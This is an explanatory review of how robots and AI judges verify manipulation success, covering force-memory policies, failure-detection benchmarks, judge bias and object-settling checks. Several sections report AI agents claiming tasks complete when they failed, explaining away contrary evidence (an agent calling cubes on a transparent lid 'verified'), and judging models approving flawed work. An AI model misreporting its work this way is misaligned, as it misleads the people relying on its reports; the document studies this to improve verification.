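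The grasp check can still work with an error that large. An estimate that is always 10 centimetres too far left can still show that the object rose. The placement check is more vulnerable because it compares the estimated position with a fixed target, so an object 10 centimetres from the target could appear to be on it.

ProbeAct also steers the arm away from places where it has repeatedly failed. With ProbeAct, the OpenVLA-OFT policy completed 74.1% of the tasks in a simulated benchmark, up from 69.6%. In one group of tasks that the policy could complete with or without ProbeAct, the system added only about six steps to an average of 114. These results are for the whole system and don't measure how often its checks accept a failed grasp or placement. Zhang and colleagues did not test it on a real robot, where soft objects and noisy sensors could make the differences it relies on harder to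 detect.

### Remembering earlier forces

Some differences between states disappear before the robot checks for them. Pressing a button that barely moves may leave the image unchanged, so a robot told to press it three times cannot tell from the current image how many presses remain. But each press produces a sharp peak in the force readings. *FM-VLA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave a real two-armed robot a compressed record of these readings, together with its joint positions over the last second. The robot had to press a button or wipe a bowl one, two or three times and stop, or find a block under one of two identical cups.

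The robot succeeded in 83.3% of 54 trials, compared with 53.7% for a policy that remembered earlier images and 27.8% for one without memory. A trial counted as a success only if the robot also came to a stable stop, so the test included recognising when to finish. On the button task, the robot never succeeded with a force record alone and succeeded in 2 of 18 trials with joint positions alone, but it succeeded in 13 with both. On the cup task, joint positions alone were enough in all 18 trials.

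A longer record usually means that more of the task is complete, so the policy could learn to rely on the record's length and ignore its contents. To prevent this, the researchers added up to 10 seconds of meaningless noise to the start of each training record, which made its length unreliable. A completion check with memory could learn the same shortcut and report success just because enough time had passed.

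### HIRE

Li and colleagues designed HIRE for moments that look the same but follow different contacts. They call the problem visual interaction-state aliasing and define it as two moments, t and t′, under the same instruction with

Iₜ ≈ Iₜ′, zₜ ≠ zₜ′ and aₜ* ≠ aₜ′*

where I is the image, z is the hidden state left by earlier contact and a* is the correct next action. For example, a gripper just above a transparent object looks the same before and after it has touched the surface to find its height. Before the touch it should keep descending, and afterwards it should back off and prepare to grasp.

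The system works as follows:

1. A sensor measures three forces and three torques 100 times a second.
2. The software reduces these to 25 readings a second by keeping the one with the largest force in each short interval. If four readings are 0, 0, 8 and 0 newtons, it keeps the 8, whereas an average would shrink the jolt to 2.
3. It marks each reading with the time that has passed since, and a neural network compresses the record into eight lists of numbers. A 40-second record of 1,000 readings becomes the same eight lists as a shorter one.
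4. The control policy receives these lists with the camera images and the instruction, and chooses new movements five times a second.
5. During contact, a faster controller takes over and adjusts the motion 50 times a second. When contact ends, the policy resumes with the new forces in its record.

The policy could often choose well from images alone, so it might have learned to ignore the force record. The network was therefore also trained to predict the next forces from the eight lists, which encouraged it to keep information about contact.

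Li and colleagues compared HIRE with seven other methods on a real arm, training them all on the same 300 demonstrations per task. The tasks were picking up and placing a transparent object, plugging in and removing an electric-vehicle connector, and turning a latch to its stop. The table shows how many attempts out of 30 reached the final stage.

| Method | Transparent object | Connector | Latch |
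|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| π0.5 with current force reading | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| FM-VLA | 14 | 6 | 5 |
| RDP | 20 | 7 | 11 |
| Force Policy | 17 | 11 | 9 |
| HIRE | 28 | 27 | 27 |

Two other methods, TA-VLA and ForceVLA, did not beat the best of these competing methods on any task. On transparent objects that were not in the training data, HIRE succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 14 for RDP, the next best.

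The table doesn't isolate the value of memory, because HIRE also has the fast controller. FM-VLA stores past forces but lacks such a controller, while RDP and Force Policy react quickly but don't keep a long force record. A separate test of the policy's choices at look-alike moments gives clearer evidence. Shuffling the order of the stored forces markedly reduced balanced accuracy, so the policy was using the sequence of events as well as the fact that contact had occurred.

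The latch shows why a force record can be more informative than a final image. When the latch reached its stop, the force rose sharply in the direction of turning. When something inside blocked it, the main force pointed towards or away from the pivot. When the gripper lost contact, the turning force dropped quickly. A completion check could use these patterns to tell a finished turn from a jam.

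HIRE has no such check and does not separately report whether it has succeeded. The researchers inferred its judgment from the movements it chose. Its results show that a force record can help a robot decide whether to continue, but they do not include a rate of false successes. A classifier that reports success or failure could be trained on the eight lists of numbers and tested against ground truth.

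### Where tests and records fall short

A test can cause the failure it is meant to detect. The 10-newton tug in the earlier example caught 27 loose plugs but pulled out 2 of 70 good ones, which may be worthwhile. If a better robot left only 10 of every 1,000 plugs loose, the same tug would catch 9 of them but pull out about 28 of the 990 good ones. The robot can put those back, but each reinsertion could fail. Testing is easier to justify when the robot cannot undo its next step.

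A test can also cause a failure after the robot has taken the reading it uses to judge success. For example, a plug may hold during a tug but work loose as the gripper releases the cable. The robot should therefore inspect the result again after the test, and sometimes once more after a wait.

Some states remain ambiguous after every safe test. A jammed plug may resist a gentle tug just as a latched one does, and a pull strong enough to tell them apart might break the latch. A tug also cannot show whether current flows through the contacts, and a robot may not be allowed to open a sealed package to check its contents. In these cases, there is still a ceiling on accuracy even with the readings taken after the test. The robot needs a different sensor, such as an electrical tester for the plug, or the option of a verdict other than yes or no. *RoboHarn-Evo* (2026) describes a system for improving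 a robot's skills whose verification rules return "unverified" when evidence is missing, hidden or contradictory.

A robot's memory is reliable only while nothing changes without the robot noticing. A force sensor on the arm can no longer measure a door once the gripper lets go. If the door then springs open, the record still contains the forces from when it latched successfully. A camera pointed at the door could correct the record, but only if the change is visible. If someone swaps two identical cups while the robot is looking elsewhere, a robot that remembers where it has searched will look under the same empty cup again and leave the other untouched.

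## Why judging models lean towards success when the evidence is unclear

When the available evidence does not show whether a task succeeded, many vision-language models that must answer yes or no report success, though some report failure. A verdict can be wrong because the evidence is missing, as when a loose plug looks exactly like a latched one, or because the model misreads the evidence or gives it too little weight.

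When evidence is missing, the judging model needs another view, sensor or physical test, but when it has misread the evidence, a better model or a better question may be enough. Researchers can distinguish the two problems by keeping the evidence the same and changing only how the model receives it. When Bai and colleagues did this, they found that most of the failures could be recognised from images the agents had already received.

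When most attempts succeed, success is the better guess in unclear cases. A judge is biased if it passes more failures than the evidence and the usual success rate justify. To detect this bias, one has to compare the share of failures it passes with the share of successes it rejects. Balanced accuracy alone doesn't show which way a judge leans. It is 0.75 for a judge that passes 40% of failures and rejects 10% of successes, and also for one that passes 10% of failures and rejects 40% of successes.

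### Thirteen judges and 2,197 attempts

FailBench, the benchmark by Navasardyan and colleagues, contains 1,176 failed and 1,021 successful attempts from 14 public collections, 12 recorded on real robots and two in simulation. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally. People staged most of the others or created them afterwards by altering a recording or its label. The researchers used the outcome labels that came with each collection, but inspected about a quarter of the attempts and replaced any whose label looked wrong or ambiguous. They also left out intermediate categories such as "partial progress", so the benchmark omits some of the cases that are hardest to judge.

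Each judge received the instruction and a recording, usually a video or 32 frames, and had to say whether the attempt had succeeded. Six of the 13 judges were general-purpose vision-language models, two were general robotics models, and five were specialists in detecting failures. Gemini 3 Flash had the best mean balanced accuracy when every collection had equal weight, at 0.77, followed by Gemma-4-31B-it at 0.75. When all attempts were pooled, Gemma scored 0.76 and Gemini 0.74. The test included no Claude models or models from the GPT-6 family, so it does not show how well the strongest current models would do.

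Scores depended heavily on the collection, as these five examples show.

| Collection | Attempts | Mean of 13 judges | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged grasping and positioning mistakes | 60 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Picking, placing and pushing on a table | 139 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Moving items from bin to bin | 80 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Fifteen kinds of manipulation skill | 300 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Assembly of close-fitting parts | 124 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

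Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that judges do well when an object's visible movement shows the outcome, and barely better than chance when the outcome depends on contact between parts. They measured the low scores on assembly, but their general explanation is an inference, because they did not label the attempts by the kind of evidence each one required. They also suggest that the judges may not have known enough about that assembly board, or that its parts may have been too small.

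The benchmark also does not show which of the two causes applies in assembly. Nobody measured how well people could judge the same recordings, so 0.60 might be close to the best score achievable from the images, or far below it. The original collection also includes force readings, which the judges did not receive.

### Specialists and the models they came from

All five specialists scored lower than the general models from which their developers had trained them.

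| Specialist | Specialist's balanced accuracy | Original model's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Two of these differences are too small to mean much on their own. But Guardian nearly tied with its original model because of two collections that Guardian's own developers had released. On the other 11, it averaged 0.596, against 0.639 for the original model. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) similarly describes a newer specialist that reached 95.2% on the type of robot it was trained for but 78.2% on unfamiliar robots and laboratories, slightly below its original model's 79.4%.

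RoboFAC-7B shows how a specialist model can appear accurate without learning to recognise success. Its developers reported an accuracy of 80.6% on a test in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures, so labelling every attempt a failure would have scored 79.7%. On 60 attempts from the same source, half of them successful, the model labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.53. Navasardyan and colleagues calculated that the same behaviour on the original mix would give an accuracy of 81.1%, close to the published figure.

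### A dropped apple and what the counts show

The FailBench abstract reports that judging models are systematically biased towards success when the evidence is ambiguous. This claim rests on the same informal review of errors that produced the example of the grapes in the open gripper. The review mostly covered errors by Gemma, whose written reasoning the researchers could inspect, and they caution that none of the findings from this part of their analysis are statistically supported.

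One example shows that a false success can arise even when the evidence is present. Gemma reported seeing the dropped apple in the bowl, although the bowl was empty in every frame after the drop. The error occurred in the step meant to check its answer.

In other cases, Gemma identified the doubtful point but still labeled the attempt a success. Its reasoning about a failed stack ended with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another case, its reasoning left unresolved whether a toy was inside a drawer or only at the opening, and it reported success. It also accepted a bolt as inserted after the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway.

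The published counts allow a rough check of how typical these examples are. RoboFAC-7B almost always answered "failure", so nearly all its errors are successes it rejected. Navasardyan and colleagues also report how far the errors of each pair of judges overlap, and a judge whose errors overlap a lot with RoboFAC-7B's must reject many real successes. The estimates below combine this overlap with the pooled balanced accuracy and assume that RoboFAC-7B rejected 95% of the successes and passed no failures.

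| Judge | Failures passed (estimate) | Successes rejected (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 16% | 32% |

These figures are approximate, but the contrast is large. Gemini leaned towards success, while Gemma, the model that supplied the examples, leaned towards failure, and only a little over a third of its errors were false successes. A direct count is consistent with this, as Gemma recognised 73% of the 30 staged kitchen failures (the group that includes the dropped apple) and Gemini recognised 40%. The informal reading therefore explains how some false successes happen, but it doesn't establish that judges in general lean towards success.

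Several weaker models did lean strongly towards success. HY-Embodied-0.5, one of the two models for general robot work, recognised only 7% of the same kitchen failures, and its errors hardly overlapped with RoboFAC-7B's.

### The transparent lid

An agent that controls a robot has more evidence than a judge watching a recording, because it also has the commands it sent to the arm and the position where the arm stopped. Xie and colleagues tested how well agents use such evidence in LEAF, a set of 40 simulated tasks with hidden causes of failure. In one task, the gripper cannot pick up a card because the card is too thin to pinch while lying flat. In another, one of several identical-looking boxes is an empty carton that collapses under a load.

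Each task has three versions, for 120 versions in all. In every version, a script given the hidden cause completed the task and a script following the obvious strategy failed, so the tasks can be done, but not the obvious way. After each command, the agent receives images from an external camera and a wrist camera, along with the arm's readings. It has up to three attempts. To end one, it must state whether the task is complete and explain why, and it learns whether it was right only afterwards.

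Agents claimed success on 85% of their failed attempts at two visually subtle tasks, Clear Cover and Fit Container. In Clear Cover, the agent sorts cubes into two boxes, one of which has a nearly invisible lid. In Fit Container, it has to find a box long enough for a phone with transparent end caps. In 69% of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the agent mentioned something unexpected in its reasoning and explained it away as normal. Agents had inspected the scene after the final release in only 14% of the false claims.

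These percentages are based on counts, but the counts are small. Xie and colleagues do not give the denominators or a formal definition of a false claim, even in the appendix. With two tasks, three versions and three attempts, the six agents made at most 108 attempts in the main runs, and the two leading agents together made at most 36. Claude Opus 5.5 also helped to classify the false claims, though people reviewed the results. Because the tasks were designed to mislead, the percentages do not indicate how often agents make false claims in ordinary work.

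One Clear Cover episode shows how an agent can explain away evidence of failure. Opus 5.5 had to put two red cubes in a red box and two blue cubes in a blue box. It located the cubes by colour, moved them over the boxes, released them and reported that the task was complete. The red cubes were in their box, but both blue cubes were on the transparent lid. In one attempt at this task, Opus described the cubes as "all resting flat and verified".

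The researchers then gave a fresh copy of Opus the record of this attempt and told it only that the attempt had failed. While placing a blue cube, it ordered the gripper down to a height of 4.5 centimetres, but the gripper stopped at 6.1. Opus decided that it had brushed the front wall of the box. It moved the cube further inwards and tried again, but the gripper stopped at the same height. After opening the gripper and looking from above, Opus concluded that the cube was on the floor of the box. It spent its remaining moves on small sideways adjustments and never touched the lid.

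The images alone might not have revealed the lid, but the arm's readings gave strong evidence of an obstruction. Contact with the front wall could explain why the gripper stopped the first time, but it doesn't easily explain why the gripper stopped at the same height after moving away from the wall. The agent could have checked for a lid by pressing down gently in several places with the gripper closed.

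Another copy of Opus did something similar after the researchers told it that a released cube would stop on the lid. It lowered the closed gripper, met resistance at 6.1 centimetres, pushed the lid off sideways and completed the task. Opus succeeded in three of four runs when given this information, while none of the four agents whose choices the researchers examined removed the lid in 36 attempts without it. Opus's main difficulty was therefore working out what was wrong rather than moving the lid.

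False claims of success are also common when nobody has planted a hidden cause. In the long simulated tasks by Sharma and colleagues, agents sometimes ended an episode by declaring the whole task complete. They were wrong in 20 of 60 such episodes for GPT-6 Astra, 34 of 57 for Claude Opus 5 and 15 of 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol, all using the same visual interface. The agents had been told that this declaration was final and that they should check the scene first.

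### Why the direction varies

A test of GPT-5 found a clear lean in the other direction. Wu and Gao (2026), in *OSCAR*, describe a model that generates video of what a robot would do, so that researchers can compare control policies without running them on a real robot. They used GPT-5 to judge the generated videos, but first checked whether it agreed with people on 100 real recordings with human labels, half of them successes.

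GPT-5 agreed with the human label in 78 of the 100 cases. It passed only 5 of the 50 failures but rejected 17 of the 50 successes, so its balanced accuracy was 0.78. Because the sample is small, the true share of failures it would pass could plausibly be from 4% to 21%. Even so, it clearly rejected successes more often than it passed failures.

The prompt may partly explain why judging models lean towards success. Wu and Gao told GPT-5 to report success only if the robot had fully completed the task as described. They also asked for a progress score from 0 to 100, which let the model give credit for unfinished work without calling it a success. But their test differs from FailBench in the model and recordings as well as the prompt, so it can't show how much the prompt contributed.

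A larger study suggests that prompt wording has limited influence. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested models from more than 13 families as judges of web browsing, computer use and robot control. The models strongly tended to approve flawed work, which the paper calls agreement bias, and some recognised only half of the failures. The bias persisted across more than 28 designs for the prompt and scoring scale, though it was worse when the only options were success and failure. It also grew as the agent being judged became more capable relative to the judge. The robot part covered a single simulated task, hanging a tool on a stand, so most of the evidence comes from websites and desktop software.

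Andrade and colleagues suggest that training models to please human raters may lead them to confuse correct answers with agreeable ones. This is a plausible reason for a lean towards success, but not the whole explanation, since GPT-5 and Gemma leaned the other way. The mix of examples in later training can also affect which way a model leans. RoboFAC-7B tends to answer "failure", as a model trained mainly on failures would be expected to, though the FailBench comparison does not examine its training data.

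Text that accompanies the images can push a verdict either way. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, gave three judges recordings in which a robot was losing progress. Adding a false log report of progress overturned correct verdicts 10 to 35 percentage points more often than adding a neutral line. A false report of lost progress had the reverse effect on recordings of real progress. They point out that such text could result from an ordinary mistake, such as control software logging a success after an object has slipped. An agent that judges its own work also has its earlier plans and descriptions in its context, which might influence it in the same way, but their experiment did not test this.

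A single model can also make both kinds of mistake, depending on the scene. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) asked models to classify what had happened in robot recordings, which is harder than judging whether the robot succeeded. The models often reported contact and an attempted grasp when the gripper had touched nothing, and a failed grasp when the robot had succeeded. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 misclassified more than half of one control policy's successes as failed grasps.

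False successes did the most harm in the planning tests by Hu and colleagues, so a strict judge suits a planner. A strict judge is less suitable for measuring a policy's success rate, because it would miss a large share of the real successes.

### Cropping, voting and longer reasoning

The cropping that slightly improved Gemini's verdicts on UR5-Fail was part of a larger test by Navasardyan and colleagues. One model received four frames and the instruction, and drew a box around the region that would show whether the attempt had succeeded. A second model then judged the cropped recording. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, mean balanced accuracy rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and turned 160 correct ones wrong. The largest gain, almost 11 points, came from a simulated collection with a wide view and small objects. Scores fell on four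 of the 14 collections.

The researchers also tried blacking out everything outside the box without enlarging what remained. This raised Gemma's mean from 0.768 to 0.784, nearly as much as cropping did (0.787). Since blacking out part of an image adds no detail, the improvement suggests that Gemma made some of its original errors by misreading evidence already in the image. On the assembly recordings, cropping raised Gemini's score only from 0.567 to 0.591, still close to chance.

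Small disagreements between the paper's tables make a gain of this size harder to interpret. Gemini's score on the 30 staged kitchen failures is 0.40 in the main results but 0.567 in the cropping comparison, before any cropping. Gemma's mean is 0.75 in one table and 0.768 in another. Its assembly score is 0.608 in the second table, although the abstract says no model exceeded 0.60. One collection has 100 attempts in the benchmark but only 69 in the main cropping table, and the abstract gives the gain as 2.4 points. Different settings may explain some of the differences in scores, since the researchers used the most repeatable settings available when comparing versions of the same model. Comparing scores before and after cropping is more reliable than comparing them across tables, but a two-point difference between two judges may not mean much.

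Majority voting gained even less. A vote among the three strongest judges raised the overall score by two points but reached only 0.55 on assembly. Voting can even add false successes. If three independent judges each pass a certain kind of failure 60% of the time, the majority passes it 64.8% of the time. Andrade and colleagues also found that agreement bias made majority voting less effective.

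Longer reasoning did not solve the problem either, though the evidence from FailBench is weaker than its abstract implies. Gemma wrote more before its wrong answers (1,868 characters on average) than before its right ones (1,464), but difficult cases may lead to both longer reasoning and more errors. The paper reports no test that gave the same model more time on the same recordings, which would be needed to show whether longer reasoning helps. Andrade and colleagues examined methods that give a judge more computation and found that the bias persisted.

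One remedy is to have the model first describe what success should look like, given only the task and some initial information such as a picture of the starting scene, and then judge the attempt against that description. This improved failure detection by up to 25 percentage points and accuracy by up to 14. When the judge supervised a robot during a tool-hanging task, the robot's success rate rose by 8 points. The method can help a model that overlooks a requirement, but the description cannot include an obstacle that the starting picture does not show.

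### Telling an agent to check its work

Prompts that tell an agent to be careful have the same limitation. When Xie and colleagues told Opus 5.5 to verify every goal condition on the visually subtle tasks, its success rate rose from 0% to 13%. Telling it the hidden cause raised the rate to 88%. They do not give the number of runs, and the percentages would fit one and seven successes out of eight. The difference is still large enough to suggest that repeating the check achieves little if the agent does not suspect the real problem. For example, an agent that has never considered a lid can look at the cubes again and reach the same conclusion.

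LEAF-Lite, the set of instructions that Xie and colleagues developed from these failures, tells the agent how to investigate:

- Make a small, reversible test before any action that is hard to undo.
- Look again after each release, and check every goal condition before finishing.
- Recheck earlier steps whenever a new one is complete, because later actions can undo them.
- After a failed attempt, write down what happened and change an important choice, not just the speed or a small distance.
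- If a movement stops short or the gripper closes on nothing, assume that some belief about the scene is wrong and test it.

With GPT-6.1 Sol on all 120 versions of the tasks, LEAF-Lite reduced the rate of false completion claims from 22% to 14%. Success on the first attempt rose from 47.5% to 52.5%, and success within three attempts from 75% to 90%. The gain within three attempts depends on the simulator signalling when an attempt has failed, and a robot in a home might not have that feedback. The experiment tested all five rules together, so it does not show which of them reduced the false claims.

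An agent can succeed more often without making fewer false claims. Two of the three other systems in the comparison raised the rate of success within three attempts to 79.2% and 84.2%, but both had a false-claim rate of 28%, which was higher than the rate with no added instructions.

Sharma and colleagues found something similar when they gave GPT-6 Astra a recording of a successful attempt at the same task. Across 50 trials, the number it fully solved rose from 19 to 32, but the number that ended in a false claim of success stayed at 12. After two rounds of writing and revising its own guide, the agent again solved 32 and made 13 false claims. The improvement came mainly from running out of time less often. Reports of success were still more reliable with the recording, as the share that were false fell from 39% (12 of 31) to 27% (12 of 44). The agent was told to maximise success and efficiency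 when writing its guide, but was not specifically told to find better ways to recognise failure.

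## Objects that fall, roll or spill after the check

Even a correct verdict can become false if the scene changes afterwards. Such delayed failures develop in three main ways:

- Motion is already under way when the check runs. A ball is rolling towards the edge of a table, a cup is tipping, or a bottle is leaking.
- The state changes slowly. A plate creeps down a slightly sloping board, or a suction cup gradually loses its grip.
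- A later action does the damage. The robot closes a drawer, the cabinet shakes, and the cup on top of it falls over.

If the robot waits a few seconds before checking, it will catch most rolling and tipping. It will rarely catch slow changes, which may take minutes, and it cannot catch damage caused by actions it takes after the check.

LEAF, the set of simulated tasks with hidden causes of failure, includes some in which objects keep moving or damage happens later. In one task, Xie and colleagues asked agents to push a cube so that it slid at least 3 centimetres after leaving the gripper and stopped inside a square. An image from the moment the gripper loses contact cannot show where the cube will stop. In another task, a spring pulls a drawer shut, and the jerk topples bottles that the robot has already stood on the cabinet.

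Failures that develop slowly are harder to find in published experiments. The nearest case in LEAF is a shelf with a loose bracket that gives way as the robot adds jars, but it fails because of the added weight, not the passage of time. None of the 40 tasks involves creep or a leaking suction cup. The published recordings average only about 98 seconds of simulated time, which is too short to show a plate falling if it takes ten minutes to slide off a board.

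### How long to wait

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 100 placements all look right when the gripper opens, but 10 of them will fail later. The delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of 2 seconds, so the share of failures still to come t seconds after release is

e^(−t/2)

A check at 0.5 seconds misses e^(−0.25), or 78%, of the failures. It accepts the 90 real successes and 7.8 placements that are about to fail, so 8.0% of its reports of success are false (7.8/97.8). A check at 4 seconds misses e^(−2), or 14%, of the failures, and the share of false reports falls to 1.5% (1.4/91.4). To miss only 1% of the failures, the robot would have to wait 9.2 seconds.

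This works well because every additional 2 seconds removes 63% of the remaining failures. The result is different if some delays are much longer. Suppose 7 of the 10 failures have an average delay of 2 seconds, but the other 3 come from slow slides with an average delay of 10 minutes.

| Time of check after release | Failures missed, all delays short | False share of success reports | Failures missed, 3 in 10 slow | False share of success reports |
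|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 78% | 8.0% | 84% | 8.6% |
| 4 seconds | 14% | 1.5% | 39% | 4.2% |
| 10 seconds | 0.7% | 0.1% | 30% | 3.2% |
| 60 seconds | almost none | almost 0% | 27% | 2.9% |

Nearly all the quick failures happen within 10 seconds, and waiting another 50 seconds catches few of the slow slides. Catching 86% of them would take 20 minutes per placement. Short tests can also hide the problem from a designer. If the designer watches each of the 100 objects for 10 seconds, the expected number of slow slides is only 0.05, so the designer would probably conclude that 10 seconds is long enough.

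Measured settling times can have a long tail. In *SafeManip*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) describe software that monitors simulated robots for safety problems, including objects that fail to come to rest. They found no natural cut-off in settling times and chose a limit of 5 seconds. They did not extend it to cover the long tail, because 22% of the cases there had still not settled when the recording ended. Some of those objects may have been motionless, because the software also counts an object as unsettled if the gripper stays too close or the object comes to rest on the wrong kind of surface.

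The risk of damage from later actions grows with the number of actions, not with time, so waiting before the first one does not reduce it. If each action has a 5% chance of knocking the cup over, the chance that at least one of six does so is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%.

### What counts as settled

Instead of waiting for a fixed time, a robot can wait until the object has come to rest. A settled condition typically combines several requirements:

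- The gripper is clear of the object.
- A surface is supporting the object.
- The object's linear speed and angular speed are below set limits.
- All of these, together with the task's own goal, keep holding for the dwell time. If any of them fails, the timer restarts.

The check requires the fingers to have let go because a cup they are still holding up may be perfectly still. It also requires something to be supporting the cup, since a cup released in mid-air has almost no speed for the first few milliseconds. Angular speed matters because a cup can rotate about the edge of its base while its centre moves slowly.

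The dwell time rules out objects that are only briefly still. Suppose a cup rocks once a second, tilting 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) to either side. Around each end of the swing, it turns more slowly than 0.25 radians per second for about 0.13 seconds, so a check that used only that speed limit could accept it. Adding a dwell time of half a second would reject the cup, because it never stays below the limit for that long.

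SafeManip's limits can be compared with those of two other simulated benchmarks. *Benchmarking Physical Agency* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) presents WorldLeague, which scores AI systems on 60 robot tasks. The values below come from its four insertion tasks. *RoboPlayground* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns written instructions into block-manipulation tasks.

| | SafeManip | WorldLeague | RoboPlayground |
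|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Monitor every release | Score an insertion | Check that a new task's goal is stable |
| Linear speed limit | 0.05 m/s | 0.02 m/s | None |
| Angular speed limit | 0.25 rad/s | 0.1 rad/s | None |
| Displacement limit | None | None | 1 cm (2 cm vertically counts as toppling) |
| Gripper clearance | More than 1 cm | At least 2 cm | Not applicable |
| How long it must hold | One frame, within 5 seconds of release | 0.5 seconds | 50 simulation steps, after 50 steps to settle |

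RoboPlayground's values, unlike the others, are for checking new tasks before the software accepts them. The software places the blocks directly in their goal positions and runs the simulation without moving the robot. If the blocks drift or topple, the goal is unstable, and the software revises the task. A robot could use the same kind of displacement test after placing an object, but RoboPlayground does not use it that way.

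A speed limit can miss a slow slide that a displacement limit would catch. Suppose a plate slides down a sloping board at 5 millimetres per second. It would travel 30 centimetres in a minute, but its speed is only a tenth of SafeManip's limit and a quarter of WorldLeague's, so neither limit would catch it even with a longer dwell time. RoboPlayground compares the object's position with the place where it first settled. If each simulation step lasted 50 milliseconds, the plate would move 1.25 centimetres in 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, which is enough to fail the check.

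A displacement limit of D over a period T rejects average speeds above D/T, which is 4 millimetres per second in this example. A longer period with the same limit catches slower slides, but a plate sliding at 0.1 millimetres per second would still take 100 seconds to move a centimetre.

The software also has to keep the original position as its reference. SafeManip's separate rule for held objects instead updates the reference at every frame and allows up to 3 centimetres of slip between frames. This prevents a single harmless shift from counting as a violation for the rest of the grasp. However, an object sliding out of the fingers at 1 centimetre per second moves only half a millimetre per frame, so the rule would not detect it.

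Real sensors give another reason to measure displacement over a longer period. A robot without access to a simulator's records has to estimate speed from successive position measurements. If each measurement has a random error of 1 millimetre and the camera takes 20 pictures a second, the error in the estimated speed is typically

√2 × 1 mm / 0.05 s = 28 mm/s

A motionless cup would often appear to be moving faster than WorldLeague's limit of 20 millimetres per second. Calculating speed from positions half a second apart reduces the error to about 3 millimetres per second. Huang and colleagues note that their own time windows would need recalibrating on physical robots.

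### SafeManip's rule for releases

Huang and colleagues write their requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how events unfold. In simplified form, the rule for releases is

□(released → ◇settled)

The square means "at every moment" and the diamond means "now or at some later moment". The rule therefore requires that whenever the robot releases an object, the object eventually settles.

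The software monitors this rule as follows:

1. Twenty times per simulated second, it uses the simulator's record of contacts, positions and speeds to determine whether the gripper is holding an object and whether that object has settled.
2. When a grasp ends, it starts waiting for the object to settle. It does this after accidental drops as well as deliberate releases.
3. If the object settles within 5 seconds, the release passes and the software waits for the next one.
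4. If it does not, the software records a violation. It later resets the rule so that it can detect further violations in the same run.

The time limit is necessary because, without it, an "eventually" condition could fail only at the last frame of the recording. The software also doesn't count a brief gap in the contact readings as a bad release if the object never leaves the gripper before the grasp resumes.

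The rule has no dwell time, so an object passes if it is settled in a single frame. Huang and colleagues left out a dwell time because the delay could make an object that had really settled miss the deadline. The rocking cup could pass when it is briefly still at one end of its swing, and a cup that settled and fell ten seconds later would also pass. The rule detects objects that never come to rest more reliably than objects that come to rest and then fall.

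The study covered seven control policies, five of them in both simulated benchmarks, RoboCasa365 and LIBERO. In RoboCasa365, the release rule applied 1.5 to 2.2 times per run, while the rule about collisions and unsafe contact applied 8.3 to 18.8 times. Policies broke both rules at similar rates per opportunity, so a simple count of violations would understate the importance of bad releases. In a separate comparison of three versions of one policy, training on demonstrations of the target tasks made releases more stable.

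Other results combine the release rule with rules about collisions, contamination, containers and more. In runs that the benchmarks scored as successes, policies broke between 0.7% and 4.1% of the safety requirements that applied. The rate in failed runs was 1.7 to 7 times higher. For plating and serving food, however, the violation rate was higher among successful runs (about 10%) than among all runs (about 6%). These figures show that a successful final state can follow unsafe behaviour, but they are not estimates of how many placed objects later fell, because they also include violations such as scraping a cupboard before placing a cup perfectly.

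The recorded violations appear reliable. A person reviewed all 81 violations that the software found in human demonstrations, along with 19 cases that passed, and agreed with every result. That review tested whether the software applied its rules correctly in a simulator, where the software has access to every object's position. A camera-based version would make additional mistakes.

### Success at any moment and success at the end

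A simulator can determine the true state at every moment, but a benchmark must still specify which moments count. An any-moment rule counts a run as a success if the scene meets the goal at least once. An end rule requires the scene to meet the goal at the final moment. A stricter end rule requires the scene to meet the goal throughout a set period at the end of the run, called the dwell time.

Suppose a robot tries 100 times to put a cup on a shelf. In 60 runs the cup reaches the shelf and stays there, in 12 it reaches the shelf but falls off before the run ends, and in 28 it never reaches the shelf. The any-moment rule gives a success rate of 72%, and the end rule gives 60%. If the cup was meant to stay on the shelf, 12 of the 72 successes under the any-moment rule, or 17%, are false.

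The two rules give the same score if a run stops as soon as it meets the goal, because the first successful moment is then also the last. An end rule therefore offers little protection against later failures unless the simulation continues after the goal is first met. The recording also has to include the robot releasing the object. Some of the LIBERO runs that Huang and colleagues analysed ended while the robot was still holding an object, so the recordings could not include a later fall.

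WorldLeague sets the rule for each task, so a requirement can apply when the run ends, throughout an interval or after a particular event. In the four insertion tasks, the robot may put one object in a container, leave it there long enough for the software to verify it, and then take it out to make room for the next. In a similar LEAF task, a robot must leave each item on a scale until the scale beeps, then put the item back. The final scene alone can't show whether the robot succeeded in either case, because the earlier event is part of the goal.

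One WorldLeague task starts with the object already in its container, so a rule that counts success if the goal is met at any moment would pass the robot before it moved. WorldLeague kept this task for eight vision-language models, all of which left the object in place and declared the task complete. It excluded the task for the five policies that control the robot's movements directly.

Requiring stability can greatly reduce the number of runs that count as successes. In WorldLeague's three tasks that use a mirror to locate an object, vision-language models moved the object to its destination in all 24 runs, so a check based only on location would have accepted every one. Only one run, by Claude Fable 5.2, also met the stability requirement. The other 23 objects did not necessarily fall, since the stability test also rejects an object still in the gripper.

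In WorldLeague, an agent can end a run by declaring the task complete. Only 41 of the 279 runs that ended this way met the full goal. Of the 238 that did not, 196 earned no credit for any part of the task, so delayed falls are unlikely to explain most of the false declarations.

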